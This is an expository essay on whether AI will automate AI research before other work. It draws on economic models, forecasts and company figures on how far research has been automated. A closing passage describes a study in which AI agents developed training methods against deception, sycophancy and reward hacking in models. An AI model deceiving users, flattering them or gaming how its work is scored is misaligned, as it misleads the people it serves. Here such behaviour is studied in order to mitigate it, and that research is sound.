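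People can also get better at the tasks they keep. In the model in *O-Ring Automation* (Gans and Goldfarb, 2026), a worker has a fixed amount of time, so automating some tasks leaves more for the others. If the extra time raised the person's quality on task 4 from 0.90 to 0.97, the team's output would rise from 0.84 to 0.90. Good work on the last task is also worth more when the other tasks go well, so pay can rise under partial automation. Gans and Goldfarb conclude that forecasts that add up the automatable tasks in each job will overstate how many workers AI displaces, at least where tasks depend on one another in this way.

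### Jones's model of AI in research

Jones (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development*, asks how much faster a field would advance if AI did part of the research. In the model, people can do every research task equally well, while machines can do only some tasks and are better at some than at others. A laboratory has a fixed budget, pays fixed prices for people and machines, and divides its money between tasks to make progress as fast as possible. Progress depends on a kind of average of the task outputs r:

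progress ∝ (average of r^θ)^(1/θ)

The number θ is negative, and the lower it is, the more the worst-performed tasks limit the overall result. At θ = −1 the formula is a harmonic mean, the same average that appears in Amdahl's law.

Jones calculates several limits for θ = −1 and a laboratory that spends a third of its budget on machines. Each case below assumes that the relevant machines become infinitely productive.

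| What changes | Progress speeds up by a factor of |
|---|---|
| AI replaces half of the machine tasks and no human ones | 1.44 |
| All machine tasks improve, but machines take over no human ones | 2.25 |
| Machines also take over 25% of the human tasks | 4 |
| Machines also take over 90% of the human tasks | 225 |

The 2.25 is 1.5 × 1.5. Removing a third of the work would make progress 1.5 times as fast, as in Amdahl's law. The laboratory can then use the savings to hire more people for the remaining tasks, which adds another factor of 1.5. The rest of the table shows why Jones puts more weight on the share of tasks that AI can do than on how well it does them. However capable machines are, they must take over about half of the human tasks before a tenfold acceleration is possible.

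These limits depend on θ. Jones cites estimates from hundreds of scientific and technical fields, with a median of about −1, but they come from differences between the people in research teams, and machines might combine with people differently. Jones also notes that computers do in a minute regression calculations that would take a person a lifetime, yet economics hasn't advanced at anything like that rate. The bottleneck may still be much weaker in fields that are almost entirely thinking, such as pure mathematics or software design, than in drug development, which needs experiments.

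*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) applies a similar model to AI research, with a fixed number of human researchers and a fixed stock of computers. The strength of the bottleneck depends on the elasticity of substitution, which measures how far extra output on one task can make up for a shortage on another. If AI can do 90% of the tasks and its labour is unlimited, Tadepalli's formula gives a limit on research output of 10 times what the researchers would produce alone when the elasticity is 0. The limit rises to about 370 times at the baseline elasticity of 0.61, and to more than 700,000 times at 0.83, the top of the range Tadepalli considers.

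AI labour is still limited by computing power. In Tadepalli's model, automating more tasks without making AI more efficient spreads the same computing power over more work. If AI only becomes more efficient at the tasks it can already do, the tasks that only people can do eventually limit progress. Sustained acceleration therefore requires both automating more tasks and making AI more efficient.

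### Ide and Talamàs on wages

Removing AI's weaknesses makes it easier for AI to replace people, but the effect on wages before that happens is less obvious. *The Turing Valley* (Ide and Talamàs, 2026) models an economy in which every problem requires two kinds of knowledge, and AI is better than people at one kind and worse at the other. All people are identical, and machines are so plentiful that human time is the scarce resource. Workers, human or machine, can ask a helper about problems they fail to solve, but asking takes up some of the helper's time. Nobody can tell in advance which problems a helper can solve.

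Suppose, again with invented numbers, that difficulty on each kind of knowledge is spread evenly from 0 to 1. People can handle up to 0.5 on the first kind and 0.8 on the second, while machines can handle 0.9 and 0.4. If people and machines can combine partial solutions, a person can solve 56% of the problems that machines bring to them. Raising the machines' limit on the first kind from 0.9 to 1 increases this to 67%, because machines bring fewer problems that are too hard for everyone. Raising their limit on the second kind from 0.4 to 0.6 instead reduces it to 39%, because machines now solve more of the problems that people could have helped with. In this arrangement, wages rise and fall with that percentage.

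Ide and Talamàs prove that this holds more generally when partial solutions can be combined and people and machines work together. Wages rise when AI improves at the kind of knowledge it is stronger in and fall when it improves at the other kind. If people are good enough at the kind they are stronger in, wages are highest when AI is perfect at one kind and useless at the other.

The result can reverse if a helper can only supply a complete solution. Improving machines where they are weak may then raise wages, provided they are far enough ahead where they are strong. If people are weak enough at the first kind of knowledge, wages are highest when AI is as good as possible at both kinds. Ide and Talamàs note that studies of people working with AI haven't yet established which kind of cooperation is typical. In their model, no job is reserved for one kind of worker and everyone finds work at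 some wage, so it is better suited to predicting the value of human help than the order in which occupations disappear.

### Redesigning jobs around AI

The threshold rule treats a job's requirements as fixed, but employers can change them. A hospital might split nursing into two jobs, one for the physical work and one for planning and record-keeping. In the invented example, the physical job would still need a capability of 8, but the other would need only 4. Coey expects strong incentives to make jobs easier to divide for as long as AI remains worse than people at some tasks. *Endogenous Task Bundling, Skills and Automation* (Gans, 2026) finds that AI can lead firms to redraw jobs even if it automates no tasks, by reducing the information lost when work passes between people.

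Sometimes a new method removes the difficult requirement. Mollick's example is presentation slides. AI companies had their models build slides by writing code, which worked but gave dull results. Once Google's image generator could draw readable text, its software could produce each slide as a single picture instead. The models had been able to summarise the material for more than a year, so this one improvement made the product possible.

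Other requirements don't depend on ability. Drug trials need real patients, who take time to recruit and monitor, and Mollick notes that the US drug regulator requires people to review applications. In the threshold model, no level of capability can meet a rule that a person must approve the result, so full automation would require changing the rule.

### Replacing quality with quantity

Kremer assumes that two mediocre chefs can't replace one good one. Jones, by contrast, assumes that within a single task, twice as many machines can make up for each being half as productive. Tadepalli also assumes that quality and quantity can replace each other within a task, but not across research as a whole. Tadepalli doubts that any number of first-year computer science students could match a researcher like Alec Radford, who led the work on OpenAI's first GPT models.

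Which assumption is right depends largely on whether someone can check the result easily. An AI that finds a correct proof in 5% of its attempts will find at least one in 100 independent attempts more than 99% of the time, and a proof checker can pick it out. Extra attempts help much less if they all fail for the same reason, or if nobody can recognise the good answer. Mathematics and code are relatively easy to check, but they are also the areas where AI has positive offsets in the example. Research would still require a capability of 6 if it involved no coding, because judgment requires that level.

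Strength in one ability might also make up for weakness in another, which the threshold rule doesn't allow. A system that codes far better than research requires could run many more experiments, so it might not need to choose them as carefully. Suppose that every three points of surplus coding ability reduce the judgment required by one point. At a capability of 5, the uneven AI has a coding level of 8, three more than research needs. This lowers the judgment required by one point, to 3, which is the level the AI has. It could then take over research at the same capability as an AI with an even profile. But experiments on large AI models use a lot of computing power, so a laboratory may not be able to run enough of them to make up for poor choices.

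## Whether AI research or most other work would be automated first

People who agree that AI is uneven can still disagree about whether it will automate AI research before or after most other work. Epoch AI, in its 2025 essay on broad automation, expects most other work to be automated first. Besides abstract reasoning, which recent models do well, researchers have to carry a project through many months, operate software on a screen, keep track of a lot of context and coordinate with colleagues. Epoch AI argues that by the time a system can do all of this, AI will already have taken over many routine jobs.

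### What research requires

Epoch AI's main evidence is a list of 14 tasks that medical scientists perform, taken from O\*NET, a US government survey of occupations. It estimated that abstract reasoning alone would be enough for six of the tasks, such as writing grant applications, but for only one of the five most important. It also had OpenAI's GPT-4.5 sort the tasks of 12 research occupations into those that need only reasoning, those that need skilled computer use and those that need a person on site. Epoch AI concluded that much of research is physical work or requires acting independently over long periods.

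This is better evidence about medicine than about AI. At least three of the eight tasks that need more than reasoning are laboratory work: handling toxic materials, preparing tissue samples and operating instruments such as electron microscopes. AI researchers do none of these, unless "AI research" includes making chips. The rest of the argument applies to AI research too, because AI researchers also run long projects, use computers all day and work in teams. Toner and colleagues likewise expect highly automated AI research to require systems that can handle "messy" tasks, which have vague instructions and no easy measure of success.

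Epoch AI's argument doesn't require AI systems to be equally good at everything. If research demands at least as much of every ability as an office job does, any system that can do the research can also do the office job. Research could be automated before another job only if that job demands more of some ability than research does. Epoch AI's examples of common jobs are retail workers, estate agents and IT professionals. The first two fit the argument badly because retail workers restock shelves and estate agents show buyers around houses, while AI researchers can do nearly all of their work at a desk.

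#### A separate claim about economic value

Epoch AI claims that most of the economic value of AI will come from work outside research. It estimates that research and development contributed about 0.4 percentage points a year to US productivity growth between 1988 and 2022, roughly a fifth of the 1.9% annual growth in labour productivity. The US also spends about 20 times as much on labour in general as on research labour, so automating labour in general should add more to output than automating research.

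This claim could be true whichever kind of automation comes first. If AI took over every job in AI research in 2030 and half of all office jobs in 2035, most of the value could still come from the office jobs. The value of the work affects the order only by giving companies a reason to try to automate the most profitable work first. Epoch AI expects ordinary office tasks to be more profitable for AI companies, partly because a company captures little of the benefit of its research. That reason applies less to AI companies' own research, since they sell the better models it produces.

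While AI is expensive to run, which jobs are automated first may also depend more on the pay for each job than on the total wage bill. If replacing one worker took $300,000 of computing a year, it would save money on a researcher who earns $1 million but lose money on a clerk who earns $50,000. This advantage of automating research would shrink as computing became cheaper, and at $30,000 a year, replacing either worker would save money.

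### Why developers might automate their own work first

AI research needs no robots, and most of its materials are already in a form that a model can read. This distinguishes it from nursing or construction, but not from accounting or other remote jobs. Anyone arguing that AI research might be automated before those jobs too would need to identify another advantage.

AI research might be automated before most other work because a program can score some of its results, such as whether a change to the code makes training faster or raises a benchmark score. A model can then try something, see the result and try again. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* estimated in March 2026 that public models with good supporting software could complete half of the software engineering ("SWE") tasks that are easy to check, need no new ideas and would take a person between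 a month and several years. On these tasks, the AI can write its own tests and keep fixing whatever fails, so one bad decision rarely ruins the project.

However, the same author thinks that little of today's AI research falls into that class. Experiments at AI companies are often expensive, and designing them or interpreting the results takes judgment. Automatic scoring therefore gives AI a large advantage in the engineering part of the work and a smaller one in the rest.

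Developers also know AI research better than any other job. Participants at a July 2025 workshop described by Toner and colleagues noted that staff at AI companies know which tasks suit their models and naturally test new models on their own work. One employee was using internal tools to generate about a thousand practice environments for training future models, far more than he could have built alone. Companies can also train models on their own code and on records of what their researchers do. An AI company that wants to automate insurance claims has to get similar records from an insurer.

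A company that controls both the model and the work can often avoid the model's weaknesses. Workshop participants disagreed about why models then had trouble using a mouse and keyboard. Those who expected slow progress saw a sign of limited general intelligence, while others saw only a lack of suitable software. An AI company can let its models type commands instead of clicking, but a hospital may depend on programs that it can't easily replace. One counterargument is that avoiding a weakness often means leaving a task to a person. This speeds up research, but it leads to full automation only if the company can remove the task from the job.

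Mistakes also matter less in research than in many other jobs. A research group can succeed with one excellent idea among a hundred bad ones, whereas a surgeon can't make up for a fatal error with one brilliant operation. AI that is unreliable but occasionally produces excellent ideas might therefore be useful in research first. This advantage is smaller for experiments on the largest models, where a failed training run wastes a lot of computing power.

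Some jobs need a person for reasons unrelated to skill. OpenAI's *Modeling an AI jobs transition* (2026) notes that customers may want human contact and that institutions may require someone to be accountable. AI research has few customers to meet and no licensing system like medicine's, but many office jobs also lack these barriers. A company or government could still require a person to approve each step towards a more powerful model, which would keep research from being fully automated.

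Together, these advantages make a good case that AI research will be automated earlier than its difficulty alone would suggest. The case that it will be automated before routine office work is weaker, because office work is easier and shares several of these advantages.

### Research judgment as a barrier

In AI research, judgment mostly means deciding which ideas are worth testing. A comparison in Redwood Research's essay shows how far AI systems' judgment lagged in early 2026. The author gave AI systems two very large software projects and one difficult AI research task, all with results that were easy to check. On each software project, the systems did what looked like three to twelve months of useful work. On the research task, which was to improve something that people had already optimised well, they made a few days' to slightly over a week's worth of progress.

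The systems spent most of their time on small adjustments and had trouble finding good ideas, choosing between them and deciding how long to spend on each. The comparison used only one research task, so the result could reflect how little room for improvement that task had left. Newer models have also replaced the ones tested. Still, the result fits the author's wider impression that models' judgment was poor in many fields and improving more slowly than their ability to act independently.

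Judgment is hard to train because feedback comes late. The essay *Slow takeoff for AI R&D, fast takeoff for everything else* points out that evidence about whether an idea was good is sparse and arrives long after the idea. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* also notes that researchers have to manage ambiguous goals, and that it can take a long time to learn whether a new algorithm really improved a model.

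One reply is that research may need less judgment than researchers think. As the Redwood Research author understands it, much recent progress came from fairly uninteresting work that needed few new ideas. If so, very fast AI engineers with mediocre judgment could speed up research a great deal. But people would still supply some of the ideas, so this argument supports rapid progress more than full automation.

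AI's weak judgment doesn't clearly imply that most other work would be automated before research either, because managers, lawyers and designers need judgment too. If AI's judgment lags in every field, only more routine work will be automated before research. If AI has to learn judgment separately in each field, as the Redwood Research author suspects, developers could concentrate on the judgment research requires and work later on the kind a sales manager needs.

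### Limits on computing power

Automated research could speed itself up if more efficient algorithms let the same chips run more automated researchers. Epoch AI thinks such a self-sustaining acceleration would be about as likely as not if research required only researchers' effort. But AI research also requires experiments, which need chips.

Epoch AI notes that computing power for AI experiments and the efficiency of AI software have both been growing three- to fourfold a year, faster than in other areas of software. This suggests that experiments matter, though rising investment could have driven both. How much the need for experiments would limit acceleration depends on the elasticity of substitution, which here means how well extra thinking can replace experiments. If it is below 1, a shortage of experiments eventually limits progress. There is no good estimate for AI research, but one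 estimate for labour and capital in US manufacturing is 0.7. Epoch AI calculates that a value this low would end the acceleration before software became ten times as efficient. It admits that the evidence is poor and that the value for AI research could be 1 or higher.

The history of automated programming is also weak evidence for a bottleneck. Epoch AI points out that software libraries and coding assistants had already automated much of research programming without causing an explosion of discoveries. But the assistants of early 2025 were far less capable than today's. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026) judges that the leading companies are now close to handing the execution of AI research entirely to AI, so the next few years will be a much better test.

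A shortage of chips slows research, but it doesn't create work that only a person can do. A fully automated laboratory could still wait weeks for each experiment. The shortage does make weak judgment a more serious obstacle, because a laboratory can't make up for poor choices by running more experiments.

Computing power also affects how widely companies can deploy AI. Suppose that replacing any worker takes the same amount of computing power, and that there is enough to replace 100,000 people. That would be more than enough for the thousands of people whom Cotra, in *Planned Obsolescence*, counts as working on AI progress today, but it would cover less than 0.1% of the 148 million US jobs in OpenAI's analysis. Companies would probably run far more automated researchers than they have human staff, which would leave even less computing power for other jobs. So even if AI became capable of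 both kinds of work at the same time, it could replace nearly all human AI researchers long before it replaced most other workers.

### Gradual in the laboratory, abrupt elsewhere

*Slow takeoff for AI R&D, fast takeoff for everything else* offers a third view, on the pace of automation as well as the order. Every leading AI company wants to automate AI research, so any easy way of doing it will probably be in use within months, and progress should be fairly steady. Companies have less reason to hurry with other jobs until research is automated, so easy improvements can accumulate unused. Once companies turn to teaching or fiction writing, those workers may experience a more sudden change than AI researchers did. The essay's forecast is that for a year or two, public models will perform well below their potential on work unrelated to AI research.

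This view depends on an account of how models have improved. Before about 2019, developers trained each system for a specific task. From 2019 to 2023, training on more and more internet text improved models at nearly every skill without developers targeting each one. Since then, developers have again chosen which skills to improve, using selected data and practice environments. On this view, skills that developers don't target should still improve somewhat, but less than before, because the remaining skills are more specialised and less related to one another.

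AI researchers also tend to expect their work to be automated gradually. In the 25 interviews for *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), participants described AI that first speeds up programming, then takes over parts of projects while people set the direction, and eventually runs complete research cycles. One participant expected to become five times faster with coding tools. These are expectations, and they don't show that other jobs will change more abruptly.

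The evidence so far suggests gradual rather than abrupt progress. In *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides*, Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues (2026) had experienced workers evaluate AI output on more than 6,000 text-based tasks from many occupations. Over 60,000 evaluations showed little sign of sudden jumps confined to narrow groups of tasks, and performance improved continuously across a wide range of work. The essay could still be right about what happens after AI research is automated, but these results make it harder to believe that developers are leaving other work largely untouched in the meantime.

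The essay accepts that companies automate other work to earn money and attract investment, and treats this as an exception. But earning money may be as urgent as speeding up research for a company that has to pay for enormous data centres. Epoch AI advises AI companies to concentrate on ordinary office tasks because it expects these to be more profitable.

If recent trends continue, Mertens and colleagues expect AI to complete most text-based tasks at a minimally sufficient level 88% to 97% of the time by 2030. This would be rapid progress, but people could still keep most of the jobs. If a job consisted of 20 such tasks and success on each were independent, AI would succeed at all 20 between 8% and 54% of the time. Someone would still have to find and correct the failures, and some customers would want better than minimally sufficient work.

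### Whether skill at AI research carries over

Even people who expect AI research to be automated first disagree about how soon other work would follow. Some participants in the workshop described by Toner and colleagues found it self-evident that AI good enough to do AI research would succeed at many other things. Others thought that developers would first have to collect data from each industry and adapt their systems to it. Toner and colleagues identify two questions behind this disagreement:

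- How much data does a system need to learn a new task?
- How far does a field depend on real experiments that have to happen one after another?

A system that needs little data and can practise in simulation could move quickly into other fields. If it needs thousands of examples or years of trials, the rest of the economy might not visibly change until long after laboratories are automated.

Reed (2026) argues in *The Goodhart Singularity* for a long gap between automating AI research and automating most other work. The title refers to Goodhart's law, which says that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it a target. Reed thinks that AI becomes good at whatever it can practise, and that the history of AI contradicts the idea that systems accumulate a single general ability, or *g*. Programming is unusual because the code on the internet is the work itself. For most other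 jobs, the internet contains descriptions and advice, and Reed compares learning from these to training a chess program on commentary instead of games. For example, no public archive shows, step by step, how people negotiated thousands of business deals.

Reed considers three ways in which automated researchers might get around this. They could invent methods that learn from less data, but this wouldn't help where no relevant data exist. They could simulate the work, but they would have to judge their progress with tests that may be misleading. Reed cites a finding that software maintainers would reject almost half of the solutions an automatic grader had accepted on a popular programming benchmark. In business, some of the information also doesn't exist until customers respond to a real product. Lastly, the researchers could build a system that learns on the job, but Reed doubts they could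 tell a good learning method from a bad one without a wide range of real problems to test it on.

The argument is strongest for work such as starting a company or running an election campaign, where feedback is slow and depends on other people. It is weaker for much office work, because employers hold years of emails, spreadsheets and recorded calls, and AI companies already pay for practice environments that imitate particular industries. Reed accepts that a company could also hire people and record them at work, but expects this to be slow and expensive.

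The claim that AI can't become good at most things without practicing them also seems too strong. The best models of autumn 2026 worked out the rules of unfamiliar puzzle games when their software preserved their earlier reasoning. These games are short and respond immediately to every move, so they are limited evidence about jobs where a decision's consequences take months to appear.

Cotra takes nearly the opposite view in *Planned Obsolescence*. Cotra expects that once AI contributes more to AI research than people do, millions of automated researchers will make human help useless within about a year. The resulting systems would probably need orders of magnitude less data to learn new skills, including operating robots and running chip factories. After that, the main task would be to build enough machines and put them to work. This assumes that automated researchers can improve learning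 efficiency mostly inside a data centre, which Reed doubts.

Reed's scepticism makes it more likely that AI research would be automated before most other work, possibly by many years, even though it also makes an all-powerful AI seem further away. If skill at AI research doesn't carry over to other work, companies could fully automate research while their systems remained poor at many other jobs.

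### What each side assumes about general ability

In its argument, Epoch AI treats an ability such as running a long project as the same in every job. A system that learns it for research would then also have it for accounting, and research would require every ability that accounting does. If the skill is instead a collection of habits that models have to learn separately for each kind of project, accounting would require something that research doesn't, and even a routine desk job could be automated after research.

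The correlations between benchmarks can't show whether AI research or most other work would be automated first, because all models could be much further along in research than in accounting if developers have given them more practice in research. The "deep" world would support Epoch AI's assumption, and the "contingent" world would support Reed and the third view. The mixed evidence on transfer suggests that training will carry over fairly well to related office skills and poorly to distant ones.

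Jaggedness itself can push the order either way, depending on where AI is weakest.

| AI's worst weaknesses are in | Examples | Effect on the order |
|---|---|---|
| Abilities that many other jobs need and AI research doesn't | Physical work, personal contact | AI research becomes more likely to come first |
| Abilities that AI research needs more than most jobs do | Choosing experiments, inventing methods | Broad automation becomes more likely to come first |
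| Abilities that both need at about the same level | Lasting memory, reliable use of software | Both come later, and closer together |

Research would be automated before another job only if AI's weakness in what that job needs outweighs the greater difficulty of research. In the earlier invented example, research came before nursing because AI's physical skill lagged by 5 points and its judgment by only 2. If its judgment had also lagged by 5 points, research would have needed a capability of 9 and nursing 8, so nursing would have come first.

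Whether jaggedness could lead AI to automate research before it automates work broadly depends partly on what share of jobs counts as "broad". Suppose that 30% of jobs demand nothing beyond what AI research demands, and that the rest also need physical work or personal contact. Any AI that can do research can then do at least 30% of jobs. If broad automation means 25% of jobs, AI will be capable of it no later than it is capable of research, however jagged it is. If it means 50%, either order is possible. Jaggedness can therefore put AI research ahead of most jobs much more easily than ahead of routine office work.

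This limit applies to what AI can do. Employers may take years to adopt those capabilities, while an AI company can use a new model for its own research before anyone outside the company has access to it.

### Forecasts of the two events

Few forecasts give dates for automating both AI research and most other work. Redwood Research's essay gives a median of early 2031 for "parity" in AI research, the point at which losing the AI would do more damage than losing the people. It also gives a 26% chance that, by the end of 2028, a company could dismiss all its human researchers and slow down by only about 5%. Its median for parity in everything needed to produce AI systems and win wars, including mining, construction and manufacturing, is late 2034. The essay also quotes Cotra's medians, which are early 2030 for research and mid-2032 for AI production.

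The differences between these medians overstate the expected gap, because each milestone has some chance of coming very late, which pushes the median for the later one further out. The Redwood Research author's median date for AI outperforming top experts at essentially all remote work is about three and a half years after the median for research parity. But if research parity comes before 2035, the author's median for the gap is about 1.75 years.

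Other forecasts cover AI research but not most other work. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) doesn't treat research judgment and software engineering as separate skills. If judgment lags behind engineering, as it did in early 2026, the model's date is probably too early. The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) gives one forecaster's median of mid-2028 for the point at which an AI company would rather lay off its software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. That milestone covers only the coding part of research.

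Larger panels give much later dates for other work. In April and May 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* asked when most of the panel would agree that AI could outperform a very good professional in every mainly non-physical occupation. The AI would have to do so on at least 90% of the tasks, at no more than five times the cost of a person. The median expert gave an 80% chance of this before 2100 and, if it happens, a median year of 2050. Superforecasters, people with a strong record of accurate predictions, said 2047. A forecaster who held both of the experts' median views would give only a 40% chance by 2050, because the median year assumes that the event happens.

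According to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), the median forecasts in the most recent large survey of experts were 2047 for high-level machine intelligence and 2116 for the full automation of labour, which also requires employers to adopt the technology. The medians in a survey only a year earlier were 2060 and 2164, so neither estimate is stable.

Panels have also underestimated AI before. In late 2025, the median expert in the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* expected the best score on a hard programming benchmark to be 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33% soon after the survey closed. A reader pointed out that GPT-5.2 had solved five of the 15 problems and earlier models had together solved three, so the jump was smaller than it looked. The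 underestimate is still a reason to treat 2050 as a late estimate.

Much of the 19-year gap between Redwood Research's 2031 forecast for AI research and the panel's 2050 forecast for office work comes from the forecasters' disagreement about how fast AI will progress in general. The panel's definition is also far stricter than broad automation, since it covers every non-physical occupation and requires AI to beat very good professionals. The gap therefore doesn't show that AI research would be automated 19 years before office work.

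The forecasts that date both events don't contradict Epoch AI's view either. They place the automation of AI research before that of factories, mines and the work of top experts, but none gives a date for automating a specific share of ordinary jobs. A forecaster could coherently expect AI to be able to do routine office work first, then AI research, and most physical work only later.

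## How far AI research has been automated

By late 2026, AI systems at leading AI companies were writing most of the code and running many experiments, while people still chose what to research and which results to pursue. The evidence comes from the companies' own figures and from studies in which researchers gave AI systems a project and graded the result.

### What the work consists of

Measuring how much of AI research has been automated requires a list of the tasks involved. The US government's O\*NET survey is too vague for this. One of its 15 tasks for computer research scientists is to analyse problems and develop solutions involving hardware and software, which covers nearly everything an AI engineer does. In June 2026 Epoch AI drew up its own list of more than sixty tasks, based on published literature and brainstorming, and sorted them into six groups.

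| Group | Work it covers |
|---|---|
| Decide | What to work on, what to continue and where to put resources |
| Design | Research ideas and engineering specifications |
| Build | Code and datasets |
| Run | Training runs, tests, hardware and serving models to users |
| Analyse | Experiments, models, their use after release and outside research |
| Communicate | Findings, feedback, progress and decisions |

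Epoch AI split a task wherever AI might take over one part much sooner than another. For example, watching a training run for problems is separate from keeping a large cluster of chips working. Epoch AI made especially fine distinctions among tasks that require "taste", such as deciding whether to scale up a training recipe, because people disagree about how soon AI will be able to do them.

Epoch AI also rated how far current AI automates each task, from 0 to 5, but it describes the ratings as quite subjective. Even accurate ratings would be an imperfect guide to full automation, since some tasks exist only because people do the work. For example, AI systems doing research might not need to write memos for one another, so a laboratory could fully automate its research without reaching 5 on every task.

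### What the companies report

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) uses Epoch AI's categories to sort the text that the company's coding agents produce. In January the largest category was code for research and infrastructure. By August every category had grown, notably technical help and monitoring of training runs, but high-level planning was still a minimal share. The small share alone doesn't show that AI contributes little to planning, since a decision takes fewer words than a program. But OpenAI also states that people set its research priorities, judge which ideas and results to pursue, and decide whether to scale up or release a system.

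OpenAI announced that it had reached its goal of building an "automated research intern". It uses the term for a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Its next goal is to build an automated AI researcher by March 2028.

The intern still needs a good deal of supervision. Over the previous six months, people had intervened at least once in more than half of the agents' successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. OpenAI doesn't report how large these interventions were, and a one-line correction counts the same as a new plan. An AI classifier labeled which tasks had succeeded, and the analysis excluded those with an uncertain outcome.

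By mid-August, OpenAI's research organisation was using 3.1 agent-workdays for every workday of human labour. Assuming an eight-hour workday, that is roughly one agent running day and night for each person at work. By November the figure was 5.7, according to *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies*.

The August figure of more than three days per human day measures effort, although Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*, describes it as "research output". Eight hours that an agent spends on a dead end add as much to the total as eight hours spent solving the problem. Use is also very uneven, with the median researcher using more than $600 of computing a day and each of the top tenth using more than $7,000. OpenAI counts everyone in its research organisation as a researcher, including project managers.

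Other OpenAI figures come closer to measuring results. In August, the number of experiments per active experimenter was the highest since tracking began in January 2025, although the company's computing power had also grown. Several teams that held office hours for colleagues with broken experiments reported falling attendance, and one stopped holding them. The falling attendance is fairly good evidence that agents have replaced some human help, but only with troubleshooting.

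Anthropic's figures are similar. *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) reports that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code merged into the company's codebase in May, up from a few per cent before February 2025. By November the share was above 90%.

Anthropic has also published estimates on Epoch AI's scale, which *Handoff* summarises. Claude "led" less than 1% of the company's AI research work in February and 26% in August, with a person approving the results. For more than 90% of the work, Claude at least "collaborates" under close direction. It does not work fully autonomously on any part that Anthropic measured.

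*Handoff* interprets the rise to 26% as a sign that companies are increasingly handing over high-level decisions, such as whether a model is safe to deploy. The figure doesn't show this, because Claude could lead a quarter of the work without making any such decision, and the same report describes decision-making as the least automated part of research. *Handoff* argues more convincingly that if AI led every step in one line of research, that line could advance with very little human involvement, and the company-wide average would barely reflect it.

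### How much faster research has become

Anthropic has published several figures that look like estimates of how much AI speeds up its research. The first two in the table below come from *When AI builds itself*. The third comes from Anthropic's August risk report, as described in Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026).

| What the figure describes | Period | Increase |
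|---|---|---|
| Code merged per engineer per day, compared with 2024 | April to June 2026 | 8 times |
| Employees' median estimate of their output, compared with having no AI | March 2026 | About 4 times |
| Anthropic's view of its research speed, compared with having no AI | August 2026 | Significant, but not yet 2 times |

The figures can all be right because they describe different things. Anthropic says the eightfold increase almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity, because it counts lines of code and not their quality. Some of the code is also for work that nobody would otherwise have done. In April, for instance, Claude made more than 800 fixes that cut one class of errors by a factor of a thousand. The engineer in charge estimated that a person would have needed four years to make them, but they didn't necessarily move research forward by four years.

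Amdahl's law explains much of the remaining gap. If programming took half of researchers' time and became eight times faster, their work as a whole would become only about 1.8 times faster. Anthropic reports that human code review has already become a bottleneck.

The fourfold estimate comes from a poll of 130 employees, and Anthropic expects the true figure was somewhat lower. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, criticised a similar earlier survey when it reviewed Anthropic's February 2026 risk report. It objected to the small sample, the framing and the coarse response options, and pointed to its own research on how hard it is to get well-calibrated answers to such questions. It also found that Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a "no".

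METR agreed with the report that the risk of a catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6 automating research was very low, but partly because of later evidence. It also pointed out that AI could speed up research substantially, and so add to the risk, well before research was fully automated. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* notes that the report relies substantially on non-public evidence, including internal tests and the survey, which most outsiders can't check.

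A METR assessment from November 2026 looked at the models that the research produces. As *Handoff* summarises it, Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, and the company's internal AI systems were probably contributing. The rate of model improvement is a more direct measure of research progress than lines of code. But it doesn't isolate AI's contribution, since buying more chips or hiring more people can also speed up progress. The assessment also leaves out tasks without a clear specification.

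Chan and colleagues suggest tracking how researchers divide their time and how much of the research budget goes to capital. These figures would help show which work people still do and whether it is shrinking.

### Research with a score to improve

AI does best in experiments where a program can score each attempt. Anthropic tests every new model by having it speed up code that trains a small AI system, while still passing every correctness check. Claude Opus 4 made the code about 3 times faster in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times faster in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it 4 times faster. The 52-fold figure depends heavily on how inefficient the starting code was, and Anthropic warns against reading it as a speed-up of real training runs. The comparison with earlier models and with people is more informative.

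Wen, Qiu and colleagues, in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, gave Claude-based agents the less routine problem of training a strong model using only supervision from a weaker one. The score is 0% if the trained model is no better than the weak model and 100% if it matches a strong model trained on correct answers. According to Anthropic, two human researchers reached 23% in about a week. The agents reached 97%, using a combined 800 hours of work and about $18,000 of computing. They designed every experiment themselves, but people chose the problem and the scoring method. The result also didn't transfer cleanly to models of the size companies sell.

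#### Automated alignment researchers

*Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) tested a similar approach on ten kinds of bad behaviour in AI models, including deception, sycophancy (agreeing with a user's false belief) and reward hacking (exploiting a flaw in how a task is scored instead of doing what the user wants). For each behaviour, five agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel. Each agent read the literature, proposed a training method, wrote the code and tried it on a small open model for about 30 minutes on one chip. It then shared the result with the other agents and tried again, for up to 48 hours.

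A separate program scored each trained model on three to five benchmarks, whose questions the agents never saw. The score on each benchmark is the percentage by which the method closes the gap between the original model's result and a perfect one. The overall score is the geometric mean of these percentages, so neglecting one benchmark lowers it sharply. Closing three gaps by 90%, 90% and 10% gives 43%, whereas an ordinary average would give 63%.

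The best methods closed between 26% (for sycophancy) and 96% (for reward hacking) of the gap. For all ten behaviours, the top method also beat the original model on a benchmark the agents had not been trying to improve.

Chen and colleagues also gave 28 experienced safety researchers up to eight hours to come up with ideas. The researchers produced 30 ideas covering seven of the behaviours. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after 6.4 hours on average.

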